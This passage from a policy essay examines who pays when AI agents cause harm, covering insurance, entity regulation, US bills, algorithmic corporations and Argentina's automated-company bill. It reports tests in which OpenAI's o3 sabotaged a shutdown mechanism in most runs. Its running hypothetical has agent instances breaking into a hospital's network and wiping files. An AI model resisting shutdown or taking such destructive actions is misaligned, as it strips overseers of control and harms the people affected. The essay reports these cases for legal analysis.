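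Legislators could set a lower minimum for insurance, such as $5 million. The operator in the several-liability column would then pay $5.05 million of its $6 million share, and the hospital would recover $22.05 million instead of $17.05 million. But legislators might set the minimum too low, as New York's did for the taxi that hit Walkovszky.

A minimum capital requirement is a cruder alternative to insurance. Each company would have to keep a set sum available for claims, and a $30 million requirement would exclude nearly every small firm. The company would also have no insurer with a reason to inspect its testing. An insurer can cover many operators with the same reserves, as long as a shared fault does not hit them all at once. The United States spreads a similar risk among nuclear plants. Each plant carries its own policy, and all the plants contribute if an accident costs more than that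 policy covers. Large AI developers could form a similar pool.

Vladeck suggested enforcing an insurance requirement for driverless cars with a switch that would disable a car if its insurance lapsed. An API host could similarly check an operator's policy before starting an agent and cut off access when the policy expires. But nobody would make that check for a model running on the operator's own computer.

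Insurance also depends on the law making companies liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, describe it as a complement to clear tort liability, not a replacement. If a company is not liable for deleted files, neither it nor its insurer has a financial reason to prevent the deletion. For victims who have a valid claim but cannot collect it, the Expert Group suggested a compensation fund. Congress set up a fund for vaccine injuries in 1986, paid for by a tax on each dose. A tax on API use could finance a similar fund for AI, though it would raise no money from the use of downloaded models.

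### Rules for the whole developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, recommends regulating companies instead of individual models. The rules would apply, for example, to a company that spends a very large amount each year on AI research and development. They could cover how the company secures its weights, tests its models and uses them internally.

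A threshold based on research spending fits the way AI developers work. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests, before any release. A threshold based on the computation used for one model can also miss a capable model that needed less. Spending is harder to hide, and a start-up with ten employees would be well below the spending threshold. A group could split its research budget among subsidiaries, so the law would need to combine affiliates' spending, as California's SB 53 does with revenue.

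These rules would not compensate victims. A regulator might have prevented the hospital's loss by making the developer fix a fault it knew about, but the rules would not have applied to a small operator that left 40 agents unattended. They could still help victims sue, because American courts often treat a breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Legislators can rule this out, and companies are likely to ask them to.

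This proposal would be easier to enforce than most of the others because there are few such companies, regulators know where they are, and inspectors can ask for documents before an accident happens. It would be harder to enforce against a foreign developer with no local business.

### What Congress is considering

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is the federal bill closest to ordinary product liability. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, inadequate warnings, breach of express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous product.

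Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, a deployer that substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it would count as a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that any other deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay, according to LegisTrack, a website that summarises bills.

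That provision would help someone injured by a product built on a foreign developer's model, because a local company would have to answer for it. It does not solve the hospital's problem, which is that the developer is rich and the operator is poor. The hospital would benefit more from the strict liability claim against the developer. Judging by its heading, the section on developers in the U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* covers harm to a "business or consumer", so an organisation may be able to sue.

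The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system. According to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so a state could keep stronger protections. PolicySoup lists the bill as still in committee.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect a developer from civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the developer's AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model, including its known limitations and the instructions that shape its behaviour. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Within its scope, the bill would override state liability law.

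In effect, this makes the professional pay first and removes most of the recourse against the developer. A patient might still be compensated, because doctors usually carry malpractice insurance. But a doctor can only check the answers, while the developer can correct the fault for every doctor at once. The hospital's claim would be unaffected, because the hospital was not the operator's client and a file-clearing business is not a learned profession.

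Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, is mostly about preventing catastrophes. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could ask a federal court to block a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The hospital's $30 million loss is far below the damage threshold. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the draft preserves state common law on liability, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The hospital could therefore still sue the developer or a deployer for negligence.

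The draft would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks that could otherwise supply evidence for such a claim. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, it would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, unlike the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic has promised to revise the wording on state law. The draft was written for discussion with congressional offices and had not been introduced as a bill.

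The summer's break-ins have prompted more proposals. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make agent operators and developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), published on 1 October. This bill most closely fits what happened to the hospital. Senate negotiators have also drafted a duty of care for AI companies and a provision overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

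### How the six proposals compare

For the hospital, compulsory insurance comes closest to passing all three tests, but only if someone checks the policy before the agents start.

| Proposal | Can the victim identify who must pay? | Could that party have prevented the harm? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared liability for companies that work together | Good. Finding the group is enough | Mixed. Some pay for their partners' mistakes | Good if one member is rich |
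| One company pays first | Good. The statute names its role | Depends on which company legislators choose | Poor for a small operator without insurance |
| Strict liability and punitive damages for developers | Good if the victim knows which model it was | Good for hosted models, weaker for downloaded ones | Good, except for the largest disasters |
| Proportional shareholder liability | Good for a parent, poor for scattered investors | Good for a parent, poor for small investors | Good for a rich parent, poor for a small firm's owners |
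| Compulsory insurance | Good if hosts check policies, poor otherwise | Good if the insurer inspects the operator | Good up to the policy limit |
| Regulation of the whole developer | Good for regulators, who know the large developers | Good for the developer's own faults | Poor. Victims receive nothing directly |

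## Should AI agents act through companies of their own?

Most proposed reforms assume that people run the company that has to pay. Some lawyers propose letting AI agents run companies themselves, with property that a court could seize. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that existing law already allows this.

### Companies that software controls

Bayern's method uses a limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, can write almost any rules into its operating agreement. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member and signs an agreement that requires the company to follow a program's output. The founder transfers the program and some money to the company, then resigns. The company is still a legal person, but it has no owner and the program controls it. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, so Bayern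 also suggested two LLCs that own each other. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept these arrangements.

A few American states have introduced bills to deny AI legal personhood, as soniafpearson notes. Such a ban might not stop Bayern's method, because the company is the legal person and the program only controls it.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. He thought software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that criminals' businesses would benefit most because a program can copy itself and can't be arrested or deterred by prison. He imagined a program matching hired killers with customers from behind an anonymous LLC.

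LoPucki also doubted that any government acting alone could stop software from running companies. States and countries compete for companies' registration fees, and a company can move its registration quickly. If one state banned companies run by software, they could register in another. He expected this competition to end in "no meaningful regulation at all".

His point about registration rests on existing company law. His point about crime was a prediction, which is easier to take seriously now that AI agents have broken into real companies' networks. But people can already commit crimes through anonymous companies, so part of the remedy is to find out who owns these companies, whether or not software runs them.

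### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues would create a special legal form for companies run by algorithms, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", and make its owners traceable. LoPucki, by contrast, favoured banning such companies.

If the two owners of the file-deletion business set up an A-corp, they would have to disclose their names, and a sale of their shares would take effect only once it was on the public record. The company would have its own number and could own property, make contracts and be sued.

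The owners would then give the company's digital certificate, with its private key, to an AI manager, which could sign contracts, spend the company's money and settle its lawsuits. The manager could sign delegations that let one of the 40 instances read a client's archive and another spend up to $100. A public register would hold the matching public keys and could list each agent's permissions, so a client's computer could refuse any request beyond them.

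The law would treat anything an AI did under an A-corp's identity as the company's own act. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee did something far outside the job. An A-corp could not use this defence, because the law would not recognise its AI agents as separate from the company.

The company would pay for any harm out of its own assets, including the money it needs for computing. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI with almost any goal needs computing power and money to pursue it, so the threat of losing them should make it careful. The manager would give broad powers only to AIs it expected to share its goals. If it chose badly, the agents would waste the company's money on conflicting projects and the company would fail. Over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with stable goals, which would give the law the thick identity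 it needs to penalise AI directly.

The plan does not cover the break-in at the hospital. Arbel and colleagues say that an act without the A-corp's digital certificate is not legally the A-corp's act. This makes sense for contracts, since a stranger should not be able to commit the company to a purchase. But the agents that broke in signed nothing, so a statute would have to make the company liable for unsigned acts too. Investigators might still find the company through the API host, because the company would have used its certificate to buy computing.

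### What has evidence behind it

The digital signatures are the best-tested part, since web browsers use them to check billions of connections a day. A company form designed around software would not be entirely new, because Wyoming and Tennessee recognise "decentralized autonomous organizations" (DAOs), which can use software for some of their decisions.

There is less evidence that AI managers would respond to penalties as the theory requires. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their choices as the legal consequences change. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. These results suggest that models react to consequences described in a prompt, but they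 are weak evidence that a model would look after a company's money for years.

In an early trial in 2025, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude gave customers discounts and sold some goods below cost. Newer models are much more capable, so the trial is a poor guide to what they could do now.

The prediction that competition would produce well-behaved companies is based mainly on how human businesses work. But competition rewards profit rather than obedience to the law, so an A-corp that skips safety tests and is rarely caught may outlast a careful rival with higher costs. Even when a harmful company does fail, its victims go uncompensated if it cannot pay.

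The AI manager may also have little stake in the company's money, since the human owners can take it out as dividends. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that owners might let a successful AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

soniafpearson raises another difficulty, called the incidence problem. A court can take money from the company, but the decision came from some combination of model, software and instructions that may no longer exist. If the manager has been replaced by the time of the judgment, the new one pays for the old one's mistake. The penalty may still encourage the new manager to take care, if it understands why the money has gone.

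### Forty companies with $1,250 each

An owner could divide a business among many thinly funded A-corps, as Carlton did with his taxi business in *Walkovszky*. If the operator put each of its 40 instances in a separate A-corp and divided its $50,000 equally, each company would have $1,250. If one instance wiped the hospital's files, the hospital could collect only $1,250 from the company responsible.

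Arbel and colleagues doubt that many owners would do this, because each company would cost money to register and fund, and dividing a business makes it harder to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

The registration cost would deter some owners but not others. Suppose one instance has a 2% chance of causing a $30 million loss, and each registration costs $100.

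| Operator's assets | Average loss with one company | Average loss with 40 companies | Saving from splitting | Cost of 39 more registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $25 | $975 | $3,900 |
| $2 million | $40,000 | $1,000 | $39,000 | $3,900 |

The small operator would not bother with extra registrations, but it could hardly pay the hospital anyway. The operator with $2 million would save ten times the cost of those registrations, and the most the hospital could recover from it would fall from $2 million to $50,000.

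A minimum capital requirement would make splitting more expensive. If every A-corp had to keep $50,000 available for claims, 40 of them would tie up $2 million. Compulsory insurance could do more for the hospital if each company's policy was large enough to cover the loss. Legislators could also combine the assets of A-corps that have the same owners and do the same work, as Adolf Berle proposed for ordinary companies. The public record of owners would make this easier to enforce, although claimants would recover only what the owners had put into the companies.

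Arbel and colleagues would let the owners keep limited liability, at least at first. They think this would encourage people to use A-corps, and that many owners who could have prevented the harm are already liable under existing law. An owner who ordered the break-in, or carelessly created a dangerous agent, would be liable for that conduct. They also expect courts to pierce the corporate veil of underfunded A-corps, and they want judges to be strict with owners who manipulate the corporate form.

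Arbel and colleagues are too optimistic about veil-piercing. Under present law, thin funding alone is seldom, if ever, enough to justify it, and changing that would take a statute. They are willing to expand veil-piercing, or even abolish limited liability for A-corps, if experience shows a need, but some victims would go unpaid before the need became clear.

Arbel and colleagues would also eventually require agents that take significant economic actions to use registered A-corps, and require businesses to check their credentials. The rules could start with areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. The proposal doesn't rely on people choosing to use A-corps. A client might refuse to deal with an agent that had no well-funded company behind it, but the hospital never chose to deal with the 40 instances, and some trading partners would prefer not to know who they were dealing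 with.

A business that failed to check an agent's registration might be jointly liable for the harm. This liability could help the hospital more than the A-corp would, because an API host that served an unregistered agent might owe the whole $30 million. If the agent was properly registered, the host would have met its duty, and the hospital could recover only from the A-corp's assets.

### Argentina's automated companies

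On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace much of the country's company law. According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* (2026), the bill would let companies do business through AI agents without any employees. Such a company would need the word "Automated" in its name. The bill would separately create a type of decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) that uses blockchain technology.

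Under Article 14, an automated company would also have to declare its automation in its charter and would be liable with its assets for harm its AI agents cause, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the three scholars who proposed the A-corp. If a court read that liability rule literally, the hospital might not have to prove that anyone was careless, but it could still collect no more than the company had.

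The post calls the name requirement "a label, not a leash" and objects that the bill has no register of keys and no disclosure of real owners, so a victim may not be able to find out whose agents did the damage. A 2024 Argentine law on money laundering already provides for a central register of companies' real owners, which may narrow this gap if it covers automated companies and victims can use it. The register would not show which company was running a particular agent.

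Other parts of the bill could make ownership harder to trace. Marval reports that one person could be the sole owner of any type of company, and that single-owner companies could hold shares in each other. An owner could therefore put each agent at the end of a chain of companies. Public registries could not add restrictions beyond those in the law, so an official who noticed such a chain might have little power to stop it.

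This is close to what LoPucki feared, since an owner could register in Argentina and run agents that do damage in California. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries could demand proper credentials before letting a foreign A-corp use their markets or buy computing there. This should work on operators that need an American host or American clients, but an operator with downloaded weights and its own computers could ignore the demand.

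The government argues partly that Argentina should try something new. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, told senators there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe, as Ybarra (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. Convergencia Latina quotes him as saying, "Will this work? We don't know", and adding that it was "absolutely" worth trying. This is a candid argument for an experiment, but the risk of failure would fall partly on strangers with no share in the profits.

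Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports objections to the reform over liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Civil society groups argue in FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026) that the reform would obscure who really owns a company. Critics cited by The Next Web (2026) say that the threat of prosecution does little to deter an algorithm. They doubt that unlimited liability for the person who sets up a company (its promoter) would help much once the company makes decisions that nobody fully understands.

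The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post argues that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that it is safer for them to do so under registered names. This is a fair argument for the A-corp, but it does not justify a bill that omits most of the A-corp's safeguards.

Senators resumed the debate in committee in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026), where specialists disagreed about the bill (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026). Later that month, while the bill was still in the Senate, the government decided to amend it, mainly the part on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). A different bill in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana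 (SIMOSO)* (Cámara de Diputados), would combine automated companies with identification of their real owners and rules on human responsibility.

### Someone the court can question

Shruti Rajagopalan, who wants providers to refuse unregistered agents, thinks legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, law has given personality to nonhuman things, including Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers. In each case, she argues, the legal person acted through human officeholders, whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* reproduces the abstract of her paper.

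A dispute in India shows why the office matters. In 2017 a court in Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons and named officials to act for them. The state government asked the Supreme Court, among other things, who would have to pay if the rivers flooded. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

Rajagopalan distinguishes agents that one firm both builds and deploys, agents whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. She applies five kinds of liability law to them and finds that all five fail for the third group. Making such an agent a legal person would give the victim a defendant to name in a lawsuit, but no representative, no money and no way to stop the agent.

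Her alternative borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and road vehicles. It would require registration, identification, verification, proof that someone can pay, records of the agent's history, and a way to suspend it. Much of this overlaps with the A-corp. The main difference is that an A-corp has human owners but may have nobody in charge who can explain its decisions. Shareholders do not usually run a company, so they may know nothing about what the AI manager did.

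A human officeholder can be a formality too. In *Official Receiver v Vass* (1999), an English court disqualified a man who had become a director of more than 1,000 companies. Someone paid to sign for thousands of AI agents would be just as ineffective. To be effective, the officeholder would need the power to stop the agents and would have to face a real penalty for neglecting the job.

The table compares what the hospital could do if the operator used each approach and had $50,000.

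| Approach | Can the hospital find someone? | What could it collect from the operator's side? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayern's LLC | Perhaps the company, but nobody inside it to question | Up to $50,000, plus any claim against a careless founder |
| A-corp | The company and its human owners, if investigators can link the agents to it | Up to $50,000, or less if the owners split it, plus any claim against a careless owner |
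| Argentina's original bill | The company, if investigators can link the agents to it. Its owners may be harder to find | Up to $50,000, perhaps without proof of carelessness |
| Rajagopalan's scheme | A registered person or company responsible for the agents | As much as the required insurance or other funds would cover |

In the original example, people already run the operator and the hospital can trace it through the host's log, so turning it into an A-corp would add little. Rajagopalan's scheme would help more if legislators required enough insurance. The power of suspension in her scheme might also reduce the damage. If the instances deleted files at a steady rate over ten hours and the host suspended them after two, the loss might be about $6 million instead of $30 million. But someone would have to notice the deletions in the middle of the night and know whom to call.
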